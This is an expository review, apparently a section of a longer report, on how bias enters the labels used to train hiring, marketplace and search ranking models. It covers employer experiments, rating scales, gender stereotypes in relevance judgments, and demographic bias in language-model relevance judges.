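Asian candidates' advantage disappeared when participants saw individual scores, but the experiment does not show that these scores help Black candidates. Leung and colleagues conclude that showing individual scores erased the racial differences, yet the estimated disadvantage for Black candidates was just as large with individual scores as in the whole experiment. It lost statistical significance because it came from only a third of the participants. There was also no sign of a disadvantage for Black candidates when participants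 saw no scores at all.

The gap between Black and white candidates was largest when participants saw the chart of scores by gender. It was significantly larger than with no scores, if we treat the two groups of participants as independent. The chart contained no information about race, but Leung and colleagues speculate that it led people to think of candidates as members of groups. Longer lists also seemed to increase the gap, but the estimates for lists of two and eight candidates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ. If the effect is real, it could matter on LinkedIn, where recruiters see up to 25 candidates on a page.

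### Changing whom employers see first

Platforms can also change the order in which employers see candidates. LinkedIn does this with a method it calls representative ranking, which Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe in *What You See Is What You Get?* A model scores every candidate, then a second step reorders the list so that women's share of each page matches their share of all the profiles that fit the search. If women hold 30% of the matching profiles, they make up about 30% of each page rather than half.

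The algorithm behind this is called Det-Greedy. It fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring candidate for each position while keeping every group between a minimum and a maximum share. LinkedIn tested it on live searches, but judged it by business metrics rather than by whether women did better, according to Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*

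Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,079 people to act as employers and showed them lists of ten TaskRabbit workers, seven men and three women. Participants selected four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving, event staffing and shopping. The researchers chose lists in which TaskRabbit had put most of the women in the bottom half. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some the order from the Det-Greedy algorithm, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. With the usual position weights, this raises the women's share of exposure from about 21% to 31%, close to their 30% share of the list.

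Other participants saw the same lists with all the genders swapped, so that three men had the profiles and positions of the three women. Comparing the two versions shows how much gender itself mattered.

| Job | Women's share of picks, TaskRabbit order | Women's share, random order | Women's share, Det-Greedy order | Men's share with the same profiles, Det-Greedy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
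| Event staffing | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% | 27.6% |
| Shopping | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 28.7% |

The fairer order helped women in all three jobs and brought their share of picks close to their share of the list. It had a larger effect on first choices; for moving jobs, women made up 10.3% of first choices in TaskRabbit's order and 27.7% in the fairer one. A random order produced much of the same improvement, which suggests that the original order was a large part of the problem.

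Equal exposure did not always produce equal selections. In one of the three lists, the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and women received only 18.4% of the picks for moving jobs even in the fairer order. A reasonable preference for experience doesn't explain the whole gap, because men with the same profiles and positions received 23.3%. In the same list, participants favoured women for shopping jobs, giving them 25.8% of picks, compared with 18.5% for men with the same profiles. Across all three lists, the underrepresented men did significantly better relative to women in moving than in event staffing, so the bias seems to depend on the job.

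These choices could become labels for the next ranking model. In the fairer order, participants hired each woman for moving jobs 38% of the time on average, and each man with the same profile and position 41% of the time. A model that fits these records well will score women slightly lower for moving jobs, even though women and men had the same exposure. It will score women higher for event staffing, because participants hired each woman 43% of the time and each comparable man 37%.

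The fairer order still produces better labels than TaskRabbit's, under which participants hired each woman for moving jobs only 31% of the time. It removes the disadvantage of a low position but not the disadvantage caused by employers' preferences. LinkedIn's approach can correct each new list after the model has scored the candidates, but the scores will remain biased if the model learns from biased choices. Sühr and colleagues did not train a new model on their participants' choices, so their study doesn't show how large this effect would be in practice.

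Peng and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the number of women on a list. They wrote fictional profiles for 14 occupations, randomly assigned each one a male or female name, and asked participants to choose four candidates out of eight. When half the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender bias for ten occupations, including plumbing and software engineering. But women received 60% of the picks for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies. Men had a smaller advantage among dermatologists and urologists. Changing the number of women on the list did not remove these preferences. Only about 100 people per occupation saw each kind of list, so the study could have missed gaps of a few percentage points.

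Not all of these preferences make the labels wrong. Many participants said a friend might be more comfortable with a female gynaecologist, and comfort is arguably part of what makes a doctor suitable for a patient. It is harder to think of a similar reason for preferring male dermatologists.

### Replacing five stars with a thumb

A marketplace could also change how it asks for feedback. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* (2025) summarises Botelho and colleagues' *Nature* study of a home-services platform that switched from five stars to thumbs up or down without announcing the change. They analysed nearly 70,000 observations, all about male workers.

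Under the old system, customers were less likely to give non-white workers five stars. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in either ratings or income. Another change at the same time could explain this result only if it affected white and non-white workers differently.

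Botelho and colleagues think a five-star scale gives customers room to express a slight bias. A customer who is happy with the work but has a vague reservation about the worker can give four stars and still feel generous. But because most customers give five, a four counts as a low rating. With a thumbs up or down, customers judge only whether the work was good or bad.

This leaves open whether the coarser scale removes the bias or just stops recording it. Suppose customers are satisfied with 97 out of 100 jobs by white workers and 97 out of 100 by non-white workers, but give five stars to 87 of the white workers' jobs and 84 of the non-white workers' jobs. Under the new system, both groups get 97 thumbs up, so the gap disappears from the labels even if customers judge the workers just as they did before.

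Some evidence suggests that judgments can change as well. In online experiments, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality tended to give non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale. Such people gave non-white workers higher ratings when researchers told them to focus only on whether the work was good or bad. They still had five stars to choose from, so merging the categories can't explain this result. The instruction must have changed how they judged the work, or at least how they used the stars.

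Even hiding the bias has some value for a ranking model, because the model cannot learn a difference that the labels don't contain. But the model also can no longer distinguish good workers from excellent ones. Botelho and colleagues consider this a small loss because customers rarely agree on what separates four stars from five. Murray, who wrote about the study for Rice University's business school, reports that 85% of customers already gave five stars. A platform that wants more detail could ask several yes-or-no questions about specific parts of the job.

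Thumbs may not work everywhere, however. TaskRabbit was already using them in 2015, when Hannák and colleagues found lower ratings for Black workers. That gap was small and might reflect differences in service, but it shows that a two-point scale doesn't guarantee equal ratings. The switch should also help less when customers judge the same bad work differently depending on who did it. Sühr and colleagues cite an experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues in which women who performed poorly received worse evaluations than men who performed equally poorly. A customer who forgives a man's mistake but not a woman's would still give him a thumbs up and her a thumbs down.

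Fairer ratings may not lead to fairer choices either. Zeng (2024) studied all Airbnb listings in the United States between 2015 and 2023 and found that Black, Hispanic and Asian hosts attracted less demand than white hosts for similar offerings. Good numerical ratings did not improve minority hosts' relative performance. A model trained on Airbnb bookings could learn this difference in demand even if guests rated all hosts fairly.

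### When people have time to think

Agan and colleagues judged Facebook's News Feed against users' considered ratings of posts, but considered judgments of workers can also be biased. Participants in Leung and colleagues' experiment had money at stake and had to predict each candidate's score before choosing, yet they still hired fewer Black candidates.

Participants' predictions of candidates' scores help explain why. When Leung and colleagues controlled for these predictions, the gaps between white candidates and both Black and Asian candidates shrank by about half and were no longer statistically significant. Participants seem to have hired partly on the basis of how they expected each group to score, although the photographs carried no information about scores. More time may help people overrule a reaction they disagree with, but it won't help much if they believe the stereotype.

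In Peng and colleagues' study, women made up 59% of participants' first choices for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 60% of all four picks, so the preference was about equally strong in both. The study found significant bias only in the four picks, but the first choices provided less data with which to detect it. The results therefore don't fully support the researchers' suggestion that people may be more careful with their first choice.

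Deliberation can also push labels in the other direction. Sühr and colleagues read 100 of the longer explanations that participants gave for their choices. In about 12% of these, participants said they had tried to balance men and women. Some had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. A model trained separately on each job would learn both biases, even if they cancelled out across all the employer's choices.

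None of these experiments varied how long people had to decide, so we can't tell from them whether hires and ratings are less biased than clicks. They do show that slow, well-motivated choices can still favour one group over another when the candidates are equally qualified.

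## Do paid raters' relevance judgments carry stereotypes?

Unlike customers and employers, who judge people on their own behalf, paid raters have no personal stake in their judgments and usually follow written guidelines. They also judge texts and images more often than they judge people, so a stereotype has to enter their judgments through what a document says about women or men, or through what the rater imagines about the person searching.

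### How editors labelled MS MARCO

Much of the research on search models relies on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of about a million questions and 8.8 million passages. As Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) explain in *MS MARCO*, the company sampled questions from Bing's logs, ran each one through Bing and extracted about ten passages from the web pages it found. Crowdsourced editors saw each question with its passages in ranked order, wrote an answer using only those passages and marked the ones they had used.

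Microsoft later released the marks as relevance judgments, although nobody had asked the editors to grade every passage. Bajaj and colleagues warn that many unmarked passages probably answer the question too. *Generating a Common Question from Multiple Documents using Multi-source Encoder-Decoder Models* (2019) reports that most questions have only one or two marked passages. An editor who found the answer in the second passage had no need to mark the eighth, so the labels may also contain position bias from Bing's ranking.

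Engineers use the marks both to train models and to test them. For pairwise training, they combine a question, a marked passage and an unmarked one into a triplet. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) puts the number of triplets at roughly 400 million. In the test, a model reorders 1,000 passages for each question and scores well if it ranks the marked ones near the top. Suppose two passages answer a question about nursing equally well, one about a woman and one about a man, and editors tend to mark the one about the woman. A model that learns this preference will score higher than one that treats the two passages alike.

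A second kind of label comes from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Deep Learning track uses MS MARCO's questions and passages, but assessors grade many passages per question, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

### Anger, anxiety and power in the marked passages

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, looked for stereotypes in MS MARCO's labels. They trained the language model BERT to classify queries by gender, using about 3,700 queries that people had labelled female, male or neutral. The classifier was right 85.6% of the time in testing. They then applied it to 51,827 MS MARCO queries that had at least one marked passage, and it labelled 48,200 neutral, 2,222 male and 1,405 female. They kept all the female queries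 and drew 1,405 at random from each of the other two classes.

They then scored the marked passages with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that measures a text's psychological traits from its words. Passages for male queries scored higher on anger, achievement and power, while passages for female queries scored higher on anxiety, sadness, reward and risk avoidance. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that stereotypes are common in the documents judged relevant.

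Some of the differences don't fit stereotypes. The passages for female queries scored higher on cognitive processes such as insight, and the passages for male queries scored higher on affiliation, which the psychological research cited in the paper associates more with women. The paper shows all these differences only in bar charts, without significance tests, so some may be due to chance.

The gendered groups may also include many neutral queries. Nearly half of the classifier's training queries were neutral, compared with 93% of the MS MARCO queries it labelled. If it mislabelled 3% of the neutral queries as female or male, about 1,500 of the 3,627 gendered labels would be wrong. The labels do carry some information about gender, since by LIWC's count the passages for female queries contained mostly female references and those for male queries mostly male ones. Such errors would also tend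 to shrink the differences between the groups rather than create them.

It is less clear whether the editors caused these differences. The LIWC scores measure the wording of passages, and a passage about a boxer or a murderer will contain violent words whoever marks it. If people ask more questions about violent men than about violent women, passages for male queries will score higher on anger. Web pages may also describe women's health in more anxious terms than men's. Either gap would remain even if the editors always picked the best passage. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that relevant documents should not differ by the gender of the query, whatever the cause, but a correct answer about a war criminal has to mention his crimes.

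All four researchers later co-wrote a book with three others, *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024). It separates bias in raters' judgments from bias already present in the documents, and discusses the MS MARCO study under the second heading. A model trained on the labels could learn to link men with anger in either case, but replacing the raters would help only if the raters were the cause.

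MS MARCO would allow a better test, because it includes the passages that editors saw and did not mark. Suppose 20% of the marked passages for male queries contain angry words. If 20% of the unmarked passages do too, the editors did not favor passages with angry words. If only 12% do, the editors did favor them, but this may only be because a passage about the crime is more likely to answer a question about a murderer. To isolate a stereotype, researchers need to change the gender in a result and keep everything else as similar as possible.

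### Pictures of people at work

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) did something close to this in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They collected pictures from Google image searches for 45 occupations and arranged them in pages of eight, ranging from all men to all women. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose one picture to illustrate the occupation in an imaginary business presentation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the whole page matched the search.

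Participants preferred pictures of people whose gender matched the majority in the occupation (p = 0.025). Based on the paper's regression, they would choose an average picture of a man about 8% of the time if men held a quarter of the jobs in that occupation, and about 12% of the time if men held three quarters. A one-standard-deviation increase in how competent the person looked to other raters had about the same effect.

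The page ratings followed the same pattern (p = 0.002). In an occupation where women hold 75% of the jobs, the regression implies that replacing eight men with eight women would multiply the odds of a higher rating by five to six. Where women hold 25%, the same change would cut the odds by about 60%. These estimates are imprecise, but their direction is clear. Participants showed no significant preference for either gender in an evenly split occupation, and male and female participants did not differ significantly in any of these patterns.

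Whether such ratings are wrong depends on what the search is for. A female plumber is as much a plumber as a male one, so a lower grade for her picture is hard to justify. But a user looking at a page of eight pictures might reasonably want the mix to resemble the real workforce. The regression fits a steady rise or fall in ratings as the share of women increases, so it can't distinguish participants who wanted a realistic page from those who wanted only men.

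The photographs also differed in more than gender. Many of the women in the construction worker results were sexualised models who almost certainly did not work in construction. Kay and colleagues therefore had other raters score each picture on eight adjectives, including "professional" and "sexy", and controlled for these scores. The adjectives may not capture some real differences in quality, which would then look like stereotyping. But if these raters thought a woman looked less competent because she was doing a "man's job", controlling for their scores would hide part of the stereotyping.

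Search results can also influence what people think is typical. In Google's image results from July 2013, women made up about 45% of the people pictured for an occupation in which they held half the jobs. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate women's share of various occupations, showed them altered image results two weeks later, and asked again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. If raters prefer pictures that match their idea of an occupation, biased results could slightly shift that idea and therefore their later grades, although the team did not test the effect on grades.

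### One text about a woman or a man

Text is easier to control than photographs. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 118 gender-neutral queries about topics such as careers, child care and appearance. Each query comes with one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a female, a male and a neutral version, for a total of 708. For the query "how to become ceo", the relevant document describes a study of what enables some women, men or people to become CEOs, depending on the version. The irrelevant one is about work-life balance in the construction industry. Only the gendered words change between versions, so the female and male versions form a counterfactual pair.

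Two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the dataset and, where they agreed, recorded which gender people would stereotypically associate with a query. The query creator and both reviewers were women with a Western background, and Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a stereotype may not hold elsewhere.

Four of the dataset's creators then used it to test raters in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022). They chose six queries and had 50 US workers on Mechanical Turk grade the female and male versions of each document on TREC's scale from 0 to 3.

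| Query | Expected stereotype | Relevant text, female version | Relevant text, male version | Irrelevant text, female version | Irrelevant text, male version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is considered plus size | Female | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| How to become CEO | Male | 1.62 | 1.74 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| When do babies start eating whole food | Female | 1.74 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| What is the IQ of a gifted person | Male | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
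| How to easily clean at home | Female | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| How to build muscles | Male | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 1.30 |

Raters graded the version that fits the stereotype higher for five of the six relevant documents. None of these gaps is statistically significant, and chance alone would produce at least five out of six about 11% of the time. On average, the version that fits scored 0.13 points higher, with a margin of error of about the same size if the ratings were independent. The largest gap, 0.34 points for cleaning (p = 0.053), may have arisen because the male version mentions a "houseman" where the female version mentions a "housewife", and the unusual word made the text seem odd.

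The only significant result, for the irrelevant text about plus sizes (p = 0.048), goes against the stereotype. With 12 comparisons, there is almost an even chance of at least one significant result even if gender makes no difference. Krieg and colleagues suggest that the wording was responsible here too. The text says that many men, or many women, are underweight "even if it does not seem so", which is more surprising about men.

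Among the irrelevant documents, the male version received the higher grade all six times, by an average of 0.22 points. This pattern is clearer than the one the researchers were looking for, but nobody predicted it, so it is weak evidence until it appears in new data. The experiment left out the neutral versions, which could have shown whether raters marked the male texts up or the female texts down.

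These results don't rule out a modest bias. With 50 ratings per version, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of almost half a grade or more. The ratings were also noisy. Workers, who earned 10 cents per judgment, gave the irrelevant text about underweight men a slightly higher average than the relevant text about plus-size women. The paper's introduction describes the influence of female stereotypes as significant, but its discussion more accurately says that the data do not support any reliable conclusions. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) still cites earlier work as suggesting that female stereotypes influence relevance judgments.

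Even a clear gap could have more than one explanation. A rater who gives a higher grade to the male text about building muscles may think less of women's strength, or may assume that the person searching is a man. If most people who type that query are men, grades based on that assumption would predict the average user's satisfaction well, but rankings based on those grades would still serve women poorly.

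### Who the raters are

*MOS-Bias* (2026) reviews research in which annotators' gender, age and culture affected how they labelled sentiment, hate speech and toxicity. There is much less evidence on whether raters' backgrounds affect relevance grades. Krieg and colleagues compared ten women with ten men on two queries and found no sign that the rater's gender changed the effect of the stereotype, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of a full grade.

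*The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, 2012), an older and larger study, measured accuracy instead. It compared 263 crowd workers' relevance judgments of book pages with an existing set of labels. Accuracy was strongly related to where workers lived. Workers in Asia agreed with the existing labels least, possibly because of language. Men and women did not differ significantly overall, although women were more accurate in a version of the task with higher pay and strict quality checks, and men were more accurate in a simpler version. Older workers were slightly more accurate, and education made no significant difference.

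How often raters match the existing labels reveals little about stereotypes. Two groups can match the labels equally often but make opposite mistakes, one overrating texts about men and the other overrating texts about women. If the labels are themselves biased, raters who share the bias will look more accurate.

For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had eight search researchers regrade part of TREC's 2019 collection, with two new raters for each query. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the four-grade scale, the new raters' kappa with the original assessors was only 0.11 to 0.19. It rose to about 0.3 when the team reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant.

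Some of the disagreement was cultural. Raters from outside the United States had trouble with American topics, and the query "dog day afternoon meaning" was confusing because it could refer to a phrase or a film. Raters also imagined different people behind the same query. For a question about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one rater pictured a patient's worried sibling, and another pictured someone with medical knowledge who wanted only specific types. The second rater judged almost every passage irrelevant. Stereotypes could plausibly affect grades if raters imagine women behind some queries and men behind others, but nobody measured whether they do.

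Despite the disagreement, the new grades rank competing search systems in nearly the same order as the old ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This suggests that random differences between raters have little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't rule out the effect of a stereotype they share. If almost every rater marks down the text about a "houseman", replacing one rater with another or averaging their grades won't remove the bias.

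### What the instructions leave open

Clear instructions and training can produce much higher agreement. For *KuaiSearch* (2026), a collection of shopping searches, three annotators with e-commerce experience trained on written guidelines and then agreed on 93% of the labels. The guidelines may explain only part of this agreement, because judging whether a product matches a search is probably easier than judging whether a passage answers a vague question. High agreement also doesn't rule out bias, since every rater can learn the same mistake from the guidelines.

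Instructions can at least tell raters whom to imagine as the searcher. *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a collection of scientific abstracts, gave assessors an hour of training in judging relevance and showed them documents in random order, unlike MS MARCO's ranked lists. It told them to picture themselves writing the background section of a paper on a topic they had chosen. Assessors with such a clear task have less reason to guess who is searching. Parry and colleagues tested a similar approach, giving raters a fixed description of what the searcher wanted. But they used only three queries, and they concluded that the query's ambiguity mattered most.

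Guidelines also seem to leave raters some freedom to decide where one grade ends and the next begins. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes computer programs designed to reproduce the grades of NIST's assessors. Adding 16 human-labelled examples per topic to the guidelines raised the programs' agreement with the assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the improvement came from the first four examples, one for each grade. The paper's explanation is that the guidelines alone don't specify where the assessors drew the lines between grades.

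A slight preference could affect grades in these borderline cases, as it can with star ratings. Using two grades instead of four would leave less room for this, but it would also hide which results are excellent, and a search engine needs that information to rank the best results first.

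## Are labels written by language models any less biased?

Paid raters are slow and expensive, so many search and advertising teams now get relevance grades from large language models. Microsoft's Bing has used them since late 2022, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), and LinkedIn and Indeed use them too. A language model has no gender or race, but it learned from text that people wrote, and often from raters' grades as well.

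### How a model learns to grade

The simplest way to get a relevance grade from a language model is to prompt it for one. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple does this for its App Store. The prompt asks the model to imagine it is an App Store evaluator, presents a search and an app, defines five grades, and includes a few examples that human raters have graded.

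Apple got much better results by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, in this case on raters' grades. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while an untuned model ten times as large scored 0.38. Apple then used the small model to generate millions of labels and added them to its ranker's training data. In a live test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%. Rare searches improved most, because they have too few clicks to learn from.

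Pinterest evaluates experiments with a language model that grades how relevant posts are to searches. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*. They fine-tuned the model on about 2.6 million pairs of searches and posts that people had graded. It can label 150,000 pairs in half an hour on a single graphics processor, and its grade matches the human one 73.7% of the time on a five-point scale. Faster labelling let Pinterest grade more searches and sample them more carefully, so its experiments can now detect changes in relevance of 0.25%, compared with 1.3% to 1.5% before.

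Bias can enter these labels through the text used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict words. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Judging the Judges* that a model's concepts depend on the contexts in which words appeared, so skewed text may skew its notion of relevance. If most engineers in the text are men, the model may treat an engineering job as a better match for a search about men.

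Bias can also enter through the human grades. Fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing them, including any stereotypes they contain. If raters mark down a text because it mentions a "houseman", a model that does the same will look more accurate.

### Microsoft's test of advertising relevance

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested two kinds of language-model judge at Microsoft. The team prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to label each advertisement good, fair or bad for a query. The other judge, a Qwen-7B model that the team had fine-tuned on 700,000 labelled examples, gave the probability that an advertisement was relevant.

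The team made counterfactual pairs by replacing the advertiser's name in 2,000 retail and 878 job advertisements, which came from real logs with queries that didn't name a company. They also translated 2,000 English pairs into Chinese and Finnish. Searchers rarely state their gender, race or age, so the team wrote queries that did, such as "jobs for female" and "jobs for male", and paired them with real advertisements for jobs, housing and loans.

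Microsoft shifted most of the published figures by undisclosed constants, so only the differences between conditions are meaningful. GPT-4o labelled 1.2 percentage points fewer advertisements bad when they carried the name of a large, well-known retailer than with five other retailers' names, on average. It also labelled 4.9 points more job advertisements good under the name of the better-known of two job sites. But GPT-4o gave another retailer slightly more good labels than the large one, and Qwen-7B gave a third retailer higher scores.

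These gaps are statistically significant for GPT-4o. Because the tests compared ten runs on the same advertisements, they show that the gaps are not due to random variation in GPT-4o's answers, but they don't show that the gaps would hold for other advertisements. Swapping the names may also have changed how relevant the advertisements really were. All six retailers' names led to more bad labels than the original advertiser's name, by 2.9 to 4.9 points, perhaps because some of these retailers don't sell the product. A preference for big brands would hurt small businesses, but it is not a societal bias unless it is linked to a social group trait.

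Changing the language had a larger effect. When GPT-4o graded the same English pairs twice, 94.6% of the labels matched. Agreement with the English labels was 10.9 points lower for the Chinese translations and 12.8 points lower for the Finnish ones. GPT-4o labelled more pairs bad in Finnish than in Chinese, while Qwen-7B gave the Finnish pairs much higher scores, so neither language did worse with both judges. Imperfect translation may explain some of the changes.

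### Engineering jobs for men, nursing jobs for women

The clearest evidence of societal bias comes from the job advertisements.

| Advertisement | Groups named in the query | Group with better GPT-4o labels | Qwen-7B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | Males, females | Males | 0.867, 0.270 |
| Nursing jobs | Males, females | Females | 0.246, 0.871 |
| Loans up to $100,000 | Males, females | Males | 0.893, 0.930 |
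| Engineering jobs | White people, Black people | Black people | 0.581, 0.398 |
| Waiting jobs | White people, Black people | Black people | 0.617, 0.689 |
| Luxury houses | White people, Black people | Black people | 0.625, 0.538 |
| Low-cost houses | White people, Black people | Black people | 0.611, 0.819 |

Both judges, GPT-4o and Qwen-7B, matched men with engineering and women with nursing. GPT-4o labelled the nursing advertisement bad for males in all ten runs and fair for females in all ten. For loans, GPT-4o's labels favoured men, while Qwen-7B's scores slightly favoured women.

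The results for race are less consistent. Qwen-7B followed stereotypes, giving higher scores to White people for engineering jobs and luxury houses and to Black people for waiter jobs and low-cost houses. GPT-4o gave fewer bad labels to the queries about Black people for all four advertisements, which doesn't fit a stereotype about who can afford a luxury house. Its training may have led it to treat requests for jobs or homes "for White people" as objectionable, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

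To test whether wording alone could explain the gaps, the researchers replaced "females" with "women". This raised Qwen-7B's engineering score from 0.270 to 0.369, still far below the score for males. Replacing "Black people" with "African Americans" widened the gap for low-cost houses but eliminated the gap for waiting jobs. The results for age were the least reliable. The engineering score was 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", although the two phrases describe similar people.

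These comparisons don't show how often demographic wording changes a label. Wang and colleagues chose the GPT-4o cases because the differences were large, and altered the counts for confidentiality. Each Qwen-7B score is a single prediction for one advertisement. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

It's also unclear whether the gender stereotype came from pretraining text or from the labels. Two models from different companies showed it, which suggests that pretraining text is at least partly responsible. But Qwen-7B could also have learned it from the 700,000 labels. Testing Qwen-7B on the same queries before fine-tuning would help separate the two sources.

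People's names can reveal gender even when the query doesn't. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude and related models to select academic references from candidate papers with made-up author names. The models preferred papers with male authors' names, and favoured whichever gender was more common among the candidates' authors. Choosing references is not the same as grading relevance, but a model that grades relevance could make similar errors if it reads authors' or applicants' names.

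### What Microsoft's corrections achieved

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference for well-known advertisers. They first removed company names from the advertisements and compared the judges' output with human labels. This made no difference to Qwen-7B's accuracy when the query didn't mention a company. When it did, accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.766 on AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate relevant from irrelevant pairs. This makes sense, because someone who searches for a particular shop needs to know which advertisement comes from it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by one or two points in both cases, but the team ran that test only once.

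The second correction changed the training data. Qwen-7B originally scored advertisements with the well-known retailer's name 1.5 points higher than the average for the other five. Removing a random half of that retailer's training examples reduced the advantage only to 1.4 points, but removing just half of its good and fair examples eliminated it.

This suggests that the preference came partly from the labels, even if each label was correct. If a large retailer's advertisements are relevant more often, a model can learn to use the retailer's name as a shortcut and prefer its advertisements even when they are no better than a competitor's. A model could learn a shortcut linking men with engineering in the same way. But Wang and colleagues did not test any correction for demographic wording or language, so we don't know whether rebalancing would work for either.

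### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Teams that worry about whose views a language model reflects when it labels data could give it a persona, such as a Black woman with a college degree. If this worked, one model could stand in for a varied group of raters. Recent tests of personas have used judgments of offensiveness, politeness or sexism, where people's backgrounds plausibly matter more than they do in most searches.

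*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models' ratings with those of different groups of annotators, using a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the spread of ratings matched. When the models weren't given a persona, they matched White annotators better than Black ones. The average gap was 0.089 for models with only pretraining and 0.047 for models later trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). Differences in the number of annotators per group explain only part of these gaps. The tilt towards White annotators therefore seems to begin in pretraining.

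Personas helped the models without instruction tuning match every group better, but they made the instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, match Black, Asian and female annotators worse. The personas exaggerated how much Black annotators differed from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, while the persona of a Black annotator raised the models' ratings by 0.080. The persona of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039, even though women's ratings were almost the same as the average.

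In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, five models judged whether tweets were sexist, and all five agreed more with women than with men. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a woman raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it also raised agreement with men from 0.325 to 0.360, above the 0.336 GPT-4 reached when told to answer as a man. The persona seems to have changed GPT-4's judgments in general rather than given it a woman's point of view.

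*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) reports somewhat better results with smaller models. When prompts described each annotator by one to three traits, four of five models agreed more with people about toxic comments. Using all eight traits never worked best, and the descriptions mostly failed to help with politeness and offensiveness. Some of the gains may be luck, since eight traits allow 255 combinations and the paper reports the best one. For now, a team that wants to know what a group thinks still has to ask people in that group.

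### Errors that don't depend on social groups

LLM judges also make technical errors that can affect anyone's documents. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models' grades with those of the assessors from TREC's 2019 and 2020 search evaluations. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. When the researchers inserted the query at the start of irrelevant passages, one model graded most of them perfectly relevant, although two others were mostly unaffected. The models' confidence scores were about as high for wrong grades as for right ones, so they can't be used to find the mistakes.

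Language models can also be stricter than people. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), a model labelled 44% of documents irrelevant, while human assessors labelled only 33% irrelevant. Errors like these become a societal bias only if they affect groups differently, for example if documents about women repeat the query less often.

A language model judge may also favour rankings produced by similar models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, put search results in the best possible order according to TREC assessors' grades. In the 2019 data, this list had an NDCG of 0.892 by the human grades, while the best ranking from a language model had 0.747. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the language model's ranking scored higher, at 0.947 against 0.864.

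The reversal could arise because Gemini's grades differ from the original assessors', rather than because Gemini favours other language models. The first list is ideal only by those assessors' grades, so anyone who grades differently will score it lower. The search researchers who regraded part of the same collection for Parry and colleagues often disagreed with the original assessors. Scoring both lists with the researchers' grades would show how much of the reversal is specific to machines. Balog and colleagues also found no sign that Gemini preferred text rewritten by a language model.

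*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used eight ranking models as judges and found that each tended to give the highest scores to its own rankings and those of closely related models. This is almost inevitable, because a model that ranks a document first is likely to judge it relevant. But if a ranker and its judge both associate engineering with men, the judge will also give the ranker higher scores for results that reflect the stereotype. Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change its relevance ranking model, to avoid potential bias.

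### One judge, millions of labels

A judge that applies the same standard every time has advantages. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, suggests that LLM labels can be a stable basis for comparing search systems when a team can afford only one human annotator. This held only for measures that take the order of results into account.

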